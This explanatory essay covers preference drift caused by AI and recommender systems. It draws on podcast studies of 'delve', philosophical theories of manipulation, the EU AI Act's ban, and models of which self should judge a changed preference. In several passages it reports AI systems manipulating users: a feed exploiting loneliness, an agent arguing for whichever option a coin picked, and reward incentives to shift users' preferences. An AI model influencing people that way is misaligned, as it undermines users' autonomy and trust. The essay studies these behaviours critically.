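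A *panel begun before exposure* follows the same people from before a technology arrives. This design would have avoided the weakness of the Meta study, whose participants were already used to an algorithmic feed. Outsiders can run a panel, but people decide for themselves whether to join the service, so users and non-users may still differ. Researchers also have to guess in advance what to ask. A panel that started in 2005 might have asked about television but not about how long people could read without checking a phone.

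### When the comparison group changes too

Even with a randomly chosen comparison group, researchers will underestimate the effect if users influence non-users. Ana may send clips to a friend who has never subscribed, or grow so impatient with his long stories that he shortens them. If non-users pick up half of the effect, the measured difference between the groups halves, and researchers need four times as many people to detect it. If non-users pick up all of it, the groups look the same even though both have changed.

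This spillover may be especially strong for chatbots, because so many people talk to the same few systems. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) simulated a social network in which one well-connected source always used the same word. The word spread even to people who had no direct contact with that source.

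Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning the technology to whole towns or schools instead of individuals, since most of a person's friends are then in the same group. But neighbours tend to resemble each other, so each additional person from the same town adds less information. With 100 people from each town and a correlation of only 0.05 between them, researchers need about six times as many people as they would if they assigned individuals. Some influence will still cross between groups, because researchers can't cut a whole town off from the internet.

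### The rise and fall of "delve"

Yakura and colleagues compared words, so they didn't need to find unaffected people. They had OpenAI's models edit texts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions. "Delve" scored highest. They then checked whether people had started saying the high-scoring words more often.

Speech matters here because writing may contain text that a chatbot produced. In news writing, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words associated with AI became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. Some journalists may have picked up these words, while others may have pasted them in. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found more use of words such as "significant" in conference talks, but speakers often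 read their talks from a script.

Yakura and colleagues looked for unscripted podcast conversations. In an enlarged version of the study, they transcribed 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they built a baseline from words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided and that had shown a similar trend in use over the six years before its release.

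In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared 44 per cent more often than at baseline between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such change when they repeated the analysis using various earlier dates as the release date.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) separately studied 22.1 million words from podcasts. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common, but only five of those increases were statistically significant. Use of "delve" rose by about 47 per cent, close to what Yakura and colleagues found, but the increase wasn't significant because the counts were small, going from roughly 30 uses to 50. "Crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. The 20 words together showed a moderate increase, but Anderson and colleagues left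 open whether AI had caused it.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. When asked which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This comes close to a change in preference, although the researchers did not check whether it lasted beyond the session.

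Use of "delve" in the podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, and in science and technology podcasts it later fell to 15 per cent below its baseline. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, so speakers may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models also used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their baselines.

### Why values are harder to trace than words

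Yakura and colleagues had several advantages that someone studying values would lack. The suspected cause had an exact date, and for about 18 months one model dominated the market. The words they tracked were distinctive and had no obvious connection to AI, unlike "prompt", which people would have used more anyway as they began to use chatbots. Millions of conversations from before the release were already on record. The researchers could also count how often people said "delve" without knowing why they said it.

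Counts can also shift because the measuring tool changed. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription software. Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by transcribing every podcast with the same software.

Suppose instead that chatbots made people care slightly more about independence and slightly less about loyalty. Nobody has a monthly record of how much podcast guests valued loyalty in 2019. Getting older, moving to a city or losing a job could have the same effect, and most people now use several models that change every few months. Researchers could look for values that chatbots don't affect and use them as a baseline, as Yakura and colleagues did with words. But Yakura and colleagues couldn't rule out that ChatGPT had affected their baseline, and values are more closely connected than words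 are. Someone who cares less about loyalty may also change her mind about family, work and politics.

### What researchers can catch in time

In practice, researchers can detect drift in recorded behaviour if it has a dated cause and a distinctive direction. They can also detect changes in attitudes that are large enough to show up within a few weeks of a randomised trial.

Researchers could in principle detect slow changes in taste, but they would need random assignment that lasts for years, questions they chose before the change began, and a way to separate tastes from beliefs and habits. Companies are in the best position to do this, but a company that profits from the drift has little reason to look for it.

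Some drift becomes large enough to detect in a small sample only after a clean comparison is no longer possible. By then, almost everyone may use the technology, and those who don't may have picked up the change from those who do. At the rate of drift in the table, about 120 people in each group would be enough to detect the change by Ana's third year, but researchers would have had to assign them at random before she subscribed.

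## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence

Suppose a randomized experiment had shown that three years of using the service changed Ana's tastes. The service would have steered her, but a good music teacher also steers her pupils' tastes. Anyone who calls the service manipulative has to explain how it differs from the teacher.

Philosophers have given several explanations, and we can test them on four cases.

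- A teacher plays records to a class of ten-year-olds every Friday, with obvious delight. By summer, some of them love string quartets.
- A cigarette packet carries a photograph of a diseased lung. The photograph is real, and the risk is as serious as it looks.
- A form registers people as organ donors unless they tick a box to refuse.
- A video feed learns that when Ana opens it late at night and scrolls without stopping, she will watch longest if it shows her groups of friends talking over dinner. She scrolls like this when she is lonely. Nobody programmed the feed to look for loneliness.

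Most people would probably approve of the teacher and the warning, distrust the feed, and disagree about the form. A theory of manipulation doesn't have to match these reactions, but there should be a good reason wherever it doesn't.

### Bypassing reason

A common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means it produces behaviour without input from the person's deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) objects that very little ordinary manipulation would then qualify. If a man makes his sister feel guilty about moving abroad, she will think hard about whether to go and take her guilt into account. The feed would not count as manipulation either, because Ana considers which clip to tap even when she is lonely. The donor form comes closest to bypassing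 reason, since some people never look at the box.

A definition that instead counts every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. It covers the guilt trip and the feed, but also the photographic warning, which may tell a smoker nothing he didn't know, and the teacher, who has no argument for string quartets. Even dressing up for a job interview would be manipulative, because one smart outfit is poor evidence of what someone is like at work.

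A defender of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason can reply that emotions are sometimes rational. Lung disease is frightening, so a photograph that frightens a smoker in proportion to the danger engages his reason. This is a good defence of the warning, but the defender now needs a way to tell which emotions are appropriate, and that was much of what the idea was supposed to explain.

People defend default settings with a different argument, that the donor form must have some default, so choosing one deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. So the argument fails, but the form isn't necessarily manipulative, because anyone who reads it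 can tick the box to override the default, whereas the rival can't get back on the train.

### A fault in belief, desire or emotion

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person should attend to what matters for her choice. He defined manipulative action as the attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago does this by giving Othello false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

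In Noggle's 1996 account, the standard is the influencer's own ideals, so a manipulator tries to put someone in a state that the manipulator considers faulty. Others prefer an objective standard. A sincere quack who terrifies parents about vaccines is a manipulator by an objective standard but not by Noggle's, because he thinks their terror is appropriate.

The teacher isn't manipulating anyone, provided she thinks the music is worth loving. The warning is acceptable if the fear fits the risk, but a real photograph of a very rare complication might not be, because it would draw attention away from more likely harms. The donor form gives nobody a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. The feed is harder to judge. A clip of friends at dinner contains nothing false, but if Ana goes to bed feeling she has had company, that feeling doesn't match the evening she had. By an objective standard, the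 feed may have induced a fault. By Noggle's original standard it hasn't, because the feed has no opinion about how she ought to feel.

Nagging is a problem for this account. A teenager asks for a new phone forty times until his mother gives in. She has no false beliefs, she knows what he is doing, and her irritation is appropriate. Noggle (2025) replies, in what he calls the Mistake Account, that pressure makes people act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. This covers a mother who thinks she shouldn't buy the phone and buys it anyway, but not one who calmly decides that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

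An odd consequence of the Mistake Account is that the more the feed changes Ana, the harder it becomes to find a mistake in what she does. In her first year, she thinks on lonely evenings that she ought to ring a friend but watches clips instead, and the feed profits from her mistake. By the third year, she no longer thinks she ought to ring anyone, so she isn't acting against her own judgement.

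### Hidden influence that exploits weakness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert in this sense if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

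This account fits the feed well. Ana can't see what it has learned about her, and it works best on the evenings when she is most vulnerable. The teacher and the cigarette packet hide nothing. The donor form is a borderline case, because anyone can see the box but few people realise how much the default matters. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) attributes the effect of such defaults to inertia and the mental effort of changing them, which are weaknesses someone could exploit.

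But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects examples from other philosophers. In one, Mike repeatedly tells his adult daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. In another, Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, so Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and doesn't hide why. She relapses and loses the promotion.

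Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision anyway.

A defender of the hidden-influence account can reclassify these cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she meaningfully agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. That may just about work for Janice, but nobody coerced Zaire. Experimental evidence also suggests that awareness gives limited protection, since people who learned that a writing assistant was biased still moved towards its opinions.

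Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would not be manipulating her if she saw through him. Governments might also conclude that they should teach the public to notice tricks instead of restraining the people who use them.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has still tried to deceive. Similarly, the salesman failed to manipulate the buyer, but we can still blame him for trying. Zaire's case is a more serious problem, because the influence worked even though she saw it.

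Susser and colleagues object to hidden influence because it undermines people's autonomy, their ability to govern their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more careers to choose from and makes her better at examining her own choices. She ends up with more autonomy than she would have had without the class. Defenders of the objection can reply that the teacher still reduced her autonomy at the time. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so that critics of online services need empirical evidence to show a loss of autonomy.

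### Indifference to revealing reasons

On Klenk's account, a person acts manipulatively if and only if she aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method reveals to him whatever reasons he has to do so.

On Klenk's account, someone can care whether another person has good reasons to act and still manipulate them. A father who gets his toddler to brush her teeth by singing a silly song knows that brushing is good for her, but he chose the song because it works, not because it would show her why brushing matters. Klenk would count this as manipulation, though he suspects that it is often permissible with young children.

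Klenk originally called such influence careless, but Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls it indifferent because manipulators often plan with great care. He also bases his account on the function of the influence rather than the manipulator's aims, so that it covers software. For example, the function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, not to show them why a video is worth their time.

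The feed in Ana's case is therefore manipulative. So is the donor form, if its designers chose the default because it works whether or not anyone thinks about donation. The other two cases depend on why someone chose the method. The teacher isn't manipulating the children if she picks a quartet because it will let them hear what is good about such music, but she is if she picks whatever will fill the school orchestra, even if she plays the same record with the same delight. Similarly, the health ministry is manipulative if it chose whichever photograph most reduced sales, but not if it chose the photograph to make the danger clear.

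In an example by the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters rational arguments, but only because she thinks this is the best way to win. A sincere rival could give the same speech. Klenk still considers the politician manipulative because she cares only about what works. That is a good reason to distrust her, but it doesn't seem to show that her speech manipulated anyone. Klenk can reply that he is defining what it is to act manipulatively, not what it is to be manipulated.

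Klenk also doesn't treat "manipulation" as an accusation, which makes his account easier to defend but less useful to someone who wants to complain about the feed. By his definition, a shop that tests two colours for its "buy" button and keeps the more effective one would also be manipulative. To show that the feed is wrong and the button isn't, we would need a further theory of which indifferent influences are objectionable. Klenk accepts that his view risks classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

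### When the manipulator is software

These accounts were mostly written with human manipulators in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tests versions of a website and settles on tricks we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. We could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that what the algorithm does only resembles manipulation. We could also blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent the tricks.

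Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four dimensions instead of offering a single definition.

| Dimension | What it means | Why it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people would raise the system's reward in training | The system may never act on the incentive |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve its objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
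| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | It isn't clear what they have to be unaware of |
| Harm | The influence leaves people worse off | Someone has to choose a baseline and decide what counts as worse |

Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path runs from the feed's choices through Ana's state of mind to the feed's reward, the feed has an incentive to influence her state of mind. But a system can behave manipulatively without being rewarded for it. For example, a chatbot may copy a guilt trip from a novel in its training data.

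Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. Carroll and colleagues suggest building on a test of whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Engineers could retrain the feed on simulated users who behave like Ana, except that on lonely evenings they watch longest when shown animal clips. If the feed switched to animals on those evenings but kept showing dinners to everyone else who liked them, it would be adapting to signs of loneliness. If it still showed dinners on those evenings, the original pattern might have been an accident.

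If we define manipulation without intent, we also count accidents as manipulation. Under that definition, a feed that tries something once at random would be manipulating Ana if the attempt happened to be covert, harmful and profitable.

Leaving harm out of the definition of manipulation has a worse result, because useful teaching software could then count as manipulative. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises has an incentive to change what she believes, and she may not know how it works, but its purpose is to change what she believes about maths. Including harm requires deciding which changes are harmful, which Carroll and colleagues expect to be politically fraught. They think precautions such as better auditing are justified before anyone settles the definition.

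Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They tell these apart using the person's own meta-preferences, including those about how her preferences form.

The philosopher Ben Colburn argues that unconscious influence is wrong because it prevents people from correctly understanding why they have a preference. On this view, learning and deliberately trying to change one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction isn't.

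Applied strictly, this standard would make the music teacher a manipulator. Her pupils never asked to like string quartets, and few ten-year-olds could say how they came to. We can avoid this result by asking whether they would object if someone explained how it happened. They probably wouldn't. But Franklin and colleagues don't give an exact boundary. They conclude that people have reason to want methods of influence that serve their interests and goals and aren't manipulative, which assumes we already know what manipulation is.

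### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has to draw a boundary that courts can apply. The 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues discuss covered only subliminal techniques. Article 5 of the final Act, adopted in 2024, also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It bans an AI system that uses any of these if four further conditions hold:

1. The system has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
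2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. This ban also applies only when the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

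The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation, while "effect" suggests that nobody has to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the final text, proposed reconciling the two by counting a system as acting purposefully if it manipulated people systematically, whatever its makers intended. Similarly, under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall within the ban because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's feedback, even if no one wanted it to. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's freedom to decide.

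The Act also doesn't require the influence to be hidden. Its preamble mentions techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so Zaire's awareness of the advertisements wouldn't by itself exempt them from the ban. The ban still wouldn't apply without evidence of significant harm.

Harm is also the main obstacle in Ana's case. A lawyer might show that the feed exploits her lonely evenings and that she would otherwise have gone to bed, but it would be much harder to show that two hours of clips did her significant harm. The clause on vulnerabilities also does not mention loneliness. It might count as a social situation, but the examples in the preamble are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

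### Would you be comfortable saying so?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. It includes a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong, whether or not anyone can prove harm.

The teacher passes the test easily, since she could tell the children that she plays quartets because she hopes they will love them. The ministry could print its reasons next to the photograph. The form's designers could write, "We chose this default because most people leave the box alone," though some of them might feel a little awkward about it. The video service would have to write, "We are showing you this because you seem lonely, and you watch longer when you are lonely," and it is hard to imagine a company putting that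 on the screen.

The test misses manipulators who are comfortable with what they do, such as Adams, who told everyone what he was doing. Anthropic partly closes this gap by also instructing Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The last instruction is close to Noggle's idea that emotions should suit the situation. It allows the lung photograph and rules out Mike's speech to Janice, at least if New York is safer than he makes it sound.

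A harder problem is that a system can't disclose an influence it hasn't noticed. Suppose training on users' ratings has made a chatbot slightly warmer, and the warmth makes people slightly more attached to it. The chatbot could sincerely report that it isn't hiding anything.

The disclosure test is useful only if it covers the system's reason for making an argument as well as the argument itself. In Anthropic's experiment with 50 analysts, the agent gave honest arguments for whichever option a coin had selected. It could easily have disclosed those arguments, since the analysts were already reading them, but it would have been much more awkward to add that it would have argued for the other option if the coin had landed differently. A test that covers this coin flip too catches influence that would count as legitimate under most of the philosophical accounts, because the analysts heard good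 reasons and acquired no obviously false beliefs about the data.

The two rules differ in who applies them and when. European regulators can fine any company that offers a banned system in the EU up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but they need evidence of actual or likely harm. Claude is supposed to apply the disclosure test to itself before it answers, so the test can prevent small wrongs that no regulator would pursue, but users have to trust that Anthropic's training worked. A recommender system can't apply the test to itself, although its engineers could apply it on the system's behalf.

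### Slow steering that nobody intended

In a version of Ana's case with nothing sinister, the feed doesn't respond to loneliness, nobody at the company wants to change her, and no single clip harms her. Over three years, the feed still moves her tastes a long way towards short clips.

| Standard | Is this manipulation? |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, because she thinks about each clip, though never about the overall direction |
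| Inducing a fault | Not on Noggle's 1996 version, since nobody attempts it; on the Mistake Account, only while she watches against her own judgement |
| Hidden influence that exploits weakness | It is hidden, but it must also exploit a weakness |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes, if the steering serves the feed's function of keeping her watching; no, if it is a side effect |
| Article 5 | Only if it uses a banned technique and is likely to cause significant harm |
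| Disclosure test | Not if nobody knows about the steering |

The preamble to the AI Act mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a court could consider the small steps together. But the court would have to find that their combined effect was harmful, and Ana would testify that she likes the clips.

Some drift goes unnoticed but isn't manipulation. Podcast guests started to say "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release, and most of them presumably had no idea where they had picked it up. But the influence exploited no obvious weakness and didn't serve to keep anyone using ChatGPT.

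Slow steering may still be harmful. No single drive to work makes anyone ill, but the exhaust from a million cars can. Governments limit exhaust without accusing drivers of anything, and they could likewise require large services to measure how they change their users without first proving manipulation. The comparison doesn't extend to setting a limit, because nearly everyone agrees that lung damage is bad, but people disagree about whether a taste for short clips is.

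Unintended steering can also become manipulation without any change to the software. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that trying to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation, even without a plan to lead them astray. Suppose the company withholds its feed from a random group for three years, finds that the feed changes people's tastes, and keeps running it because they watch more. The company is then reckless at best, so on Baron's view it could be manipulating its users from the day its managers read the results. Because this gives managers a reason to avoid the experiment, there is an argument for requiring them to run it.

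Another philosopher, Sophie Gibert, argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, it violates some other right. Ana might have a right that companies not use signs of her distress to sell advertising, which the feed that learns when she is lonely would violate. It is harder to identify a right violated by the slow, unintended shaping of her tastes. She would need a right that nobody shape them without asking, but the music teacher who does so every Friday would violate that right too.

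## By whose standard a changed preference should be judged

When Ana subscribed, she would have objected to watching clips for two hours a night, but three years later she likes it. Each judgement reflects her tastes at the time, so comparing the two doesn't settle whether the change was good for her. To decide that, we have to judge the change by her earlier preferences, her later ones, or a standard independent of both.

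Whether the changed preference is good for her is a separate question from whether the service manipulated her. Manipulation can leave someone with a taste that enriches her life, and an honest friend can introduce her to one that doesn't.

### Two biased judges

One reason to use the earlier Ana's judgment is that the service hadn't influenced her yet. But if people's earlier judgments always decided the matter, nobody could outgrow anything. At ten, Ana thought coffee and kissing were disgusting. It also isn't obvious why we should use her judgment from when she subscribed rather than from five years before, when she may have found woodworking dull.

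*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences when he started using it. At that time he endorsed some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

An earlier self has more authority if she saw the change coming. In another of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Alice gave the first instruction because she expected to be tempted, which is a good reason to take it seriously. Ana left no such instruction, so her earlier objection is only our guess at what she would have said.

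The later Ana knows what an evening of clips is like, which the earlier one didn't, but her approval isn't enough to show that the change was good for her. Suppose a pill made everyone who took it glad they had, whatever else it did to them. Slipping it into someone's coffee wouldn't be a favour, even though they would approve afterwards.

The pill shows that approval is evidence of improvement only if people are more likely to approve of changes that make their lives better than of changes that make them worse. Suppose 90 per cent of people approve of a change in their tastes after it has made their lives better, and only 30 per cent approve after it has made their lives worse. Ana's approval then triples the odds that her change was an improvement. If 90 per cent approve in both cases, her approval isn't evidence either way. Disapproval is more informative, because a person who regrets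 a change does so despite any effect it had on her judgement. Many smokers wish they had never started, and their regret is better evidence against smoking than a contented smoker's approval is in its favour.

### What Ana wants to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are a person's wants, from second-order desires, which are her meta-preferences about those wants. He gave the example of an unwilling addict, who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. We can say something is wrong with the addict's craving without comparing him with an earlier or later self, because he objects to it while he has it.

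Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* applies this distinction to phones. The essay judges a habit by whether the user endorses it on reflection and whether she can keep to that judgement. It cites a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74 per cent had tried to spend less time on their phones. The essay doesn't conclude that these students are addicts, since most people also say they want to sleep more, and people can often cut back by deleting an app.

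Frankfurt's standard works well for Ana's first year, when she watches clips and wishes she were in the workshop. By the third year the wish has gone. She may have thought about it and decided that she deserves a rest, or the habit may have worn the wish away. Either way, her first- and second-order desires now agree, so by that standard nothing is wrong.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how much conflict an AI system may cause between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values. This limit has the same weakness. Ana's conflict could end because she went back to her workshop, but it could also end because she stopped caring about woodworking. The second outcome might be easier for a service to bring about, and it would also keep her watching.

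We could also ask whether Ana wants to have the second-order desires she now has, but three years of clips could have influenced that answer too. Deeper values probably change more slowly than tastes, which makes them a better standard over a few months than over a decade.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to describe preferences that adjust, without the person noticing, to what is out of reach. The fox's contentment is poor evidence that he is well off. Similarly, if a country bars girls from school and a girl there says she has no interest in education, her answer doesn't show that the ban is harmless.

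But adjusting to fewer options isn't always a loss. A runner whose knee gives out may come to love swimming, and it would be odd to tell her that her pleasure is suspect and she ought to keep wanting to run marathons. Elster distinguished sour grapes from a deliberate effort to want what one can have, but the runner may not have made that effort either. A more useful difference between her and the girl is that no doctor can restore the runner's knee, while the country could reopen its schools. The girl's adjustment may make her life more bearable, but it becomes a problem when someone uses it as a reason to keep the schools shut.

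Ana's case differs from the fox's because the service added clips without removing the lessons. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) takes a broader view and argues that, besides getting what they want, people should have meaningful options, understand the consequences, be free to refuse or leave, be able to revise their aims, and have a say in how the systems that shape their choices operate.

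Ana can leave whenever she likes, but it is unclear whether she can still revise her aims. If she decided tomorrow to learn the cello, she might not be able to put up with six months of sounding terrible. If three years of clips have made that impossible, she has lost something even by her present standards, whether or not clips are better than woodworking. However, some people deliberately give up the ability to change course. Someone who takes a religious vow does so partly because it limits what she can do later.

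### Would she accept how it happened?

The philosopher John Christman judged whether a preference is a person's own by its history. In his 1991 account, a desire is her own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on that process without self-deception or impaired judgement.

This standard handles the earlier cases fairly well. Most people would resist a pill in their coffee, but few would object, on reflection, to having learned to like coffee, so ordinary growth meets the standard.

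The test could be applied to Ana by showing her a record of her three years on the service, including which clips the service tried on which evenings and how it kept whatever held her attention. Her taste fails the test if she is appalled, but a shrug is harder to interpret, because the process produced the Ana who is judging it. Christman's condition about impaired judgement clearly rules out hypnosis. It is much less clear whether it rules out a mild impatience with anything that takes longer than a minute, which could also keep her from reading the record properly.

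The test also doesn't settle what someone should do with a preference whose history she rejects. If a pianist's father bullied her into practising, the test can show that he wronged her, but it would be strange to tell her to give up the piano she loves.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also treats the cause of a change as decisive, here for AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements. When a person's answers change, developers have to decide which ones the system should follow. Her later answers should count for more if they reflect better-formed views, but developers may have good reason to ignore the change if she has stopped considering all the information in front of her. As with Ana's viewing, they can't identify the cause from the behaviour alone.

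### Choosing for someone you haven't become

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, which teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say it's wonderful and that you can't imagine it. You have no way to check, and they are judging after the change in what they care about. Having a child is a more ordinary example.

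If Paul is right, both Anas are poor judges. The earlier one doesn't know what she is refusing, and the later one learned it through an experience that also changed her tastes. No version of Ana knows the clips well and still has her old tastes. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This may help someone who is thinking about having a child, because she knows she is making a big decision, but Ana never faced a decision of that size.

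Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and expected future selves. In a simple version with two selves, an option's value is

V(option) = w · u(earlier self) + (1 − w) · u(later self)

where w is the weight of the earlier self. Suppose the earlier Ana rates evenings in the workshop at 8 and evenings of clips at 3, while the later Ana rates them at 4 and 7. With equal weights, the workshop wins by 6 to 5. If the earlier Ana gets only 30 per cent of the weight, the clips win by 5.8 to 5.2. The result changes when her weight falls below 37.5 per cent, so someone has to justify that weight, and people will disagree about it.

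A bigger problem is that a service can change the ratings. If it made the later Ana keen enough to rate the clips at 12, the clips would win by 7.5 to 6 even with equal weights. A standard that adds up satisfaction across selves rewards anyone who can create a very enthusiastic self.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which maximizing the total of a man's scores, each given by his preferences at the time, goes against the wishes of both his original and changed selves. An AI system can either influence him or leave him alone. In his original state, he gives being left alone 5 points and being influenced 0. Once influenced, he rates both higher, at 25 and 20. Both versions of him would rather be left alone. But over three rounds, leaving him alone gives a total of 15 points, while influencing him every time gives 0 + 20 + 20 = 40.

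### Eight standards for an AI system

An engineer who builds a system that can influence its users has to choose a standard for judging how their preferences change, whether or not the choice is deliberate. Carroll and colleagues study this choice with a model in which each action can change both the world and the numbers a person would use to judge it. The model doesn't separate tastes from beliefs and moods, which those numbers can also reflect.

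In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 points a round and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing just one converts him, and from then on he rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. The table gives the totals over three rounds.

| Standard | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy theories |
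|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| The converted Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Whichever Bob lives through each round | 30 | 100 |

According to Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system trained on clicks over a long period maximises something close to the last row. They think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings is closer to using the final self as the judge, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

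Two more examples show problems with other standards. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. If the system encourages him, he becomes one and hates it. In the other, clickbait attracts more clicks today but leaves readers disillusioned with everything the feed shows them later.

| Objective | Who judges | What goes wrong |
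|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self who lives through each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final | The self at the end | Converts Bob and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Initial | The self at the start | Pushes Derek into poetry, shows clickbait, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have become without the system | Pushes Derek into poetry and shows clickbait |
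| Myopic | The present self, one step at a time | Pushes Derek into poetry and shows clickbait |
| Privileged | One self whom somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose, and choosing the ambitious Derek makes him miserable |
| Constrained real-time | The self who lives through each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter the course of anyone's preferences | Too cautious to help |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | Usually too cautious to help |

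As the row for the initial self shows, a system can change Derek's preferences even if it serves only the ones he starts with. The early Derek most wants a life of poetry, but reaching it turns him into someone who no longer has that ambition. The system still keeps him there because his initial preferences favour it.

Under the last two objectives, the system avoids most unwanted influence by doing nothing. The constrained objective leads to inaction in all five examples that Carroll and colleagues solve in their main comparison, and ParetoUD does so in four. Under ParetoUD, the system may act only if every possible self thinks the result is at least as good as having no system. It can still help Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But if one possible self objects,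 as the original Bob does, the system has to leave the person alone.

These examples are tiny, and the researchers chose the numbers. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also say that the judgments about which influence is acceptable are their own and that readers may disagree.

### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Diana is tired and lying on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being nudged at −100 points and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she has more energy, rates being nudged at 100, and wants the trainer to keep nudging her even on days when she's tired.

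Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would still want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any formula that uses only the numbers must give the same recommendation for both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if a right standard exists, it may not be identifiable from such a model.

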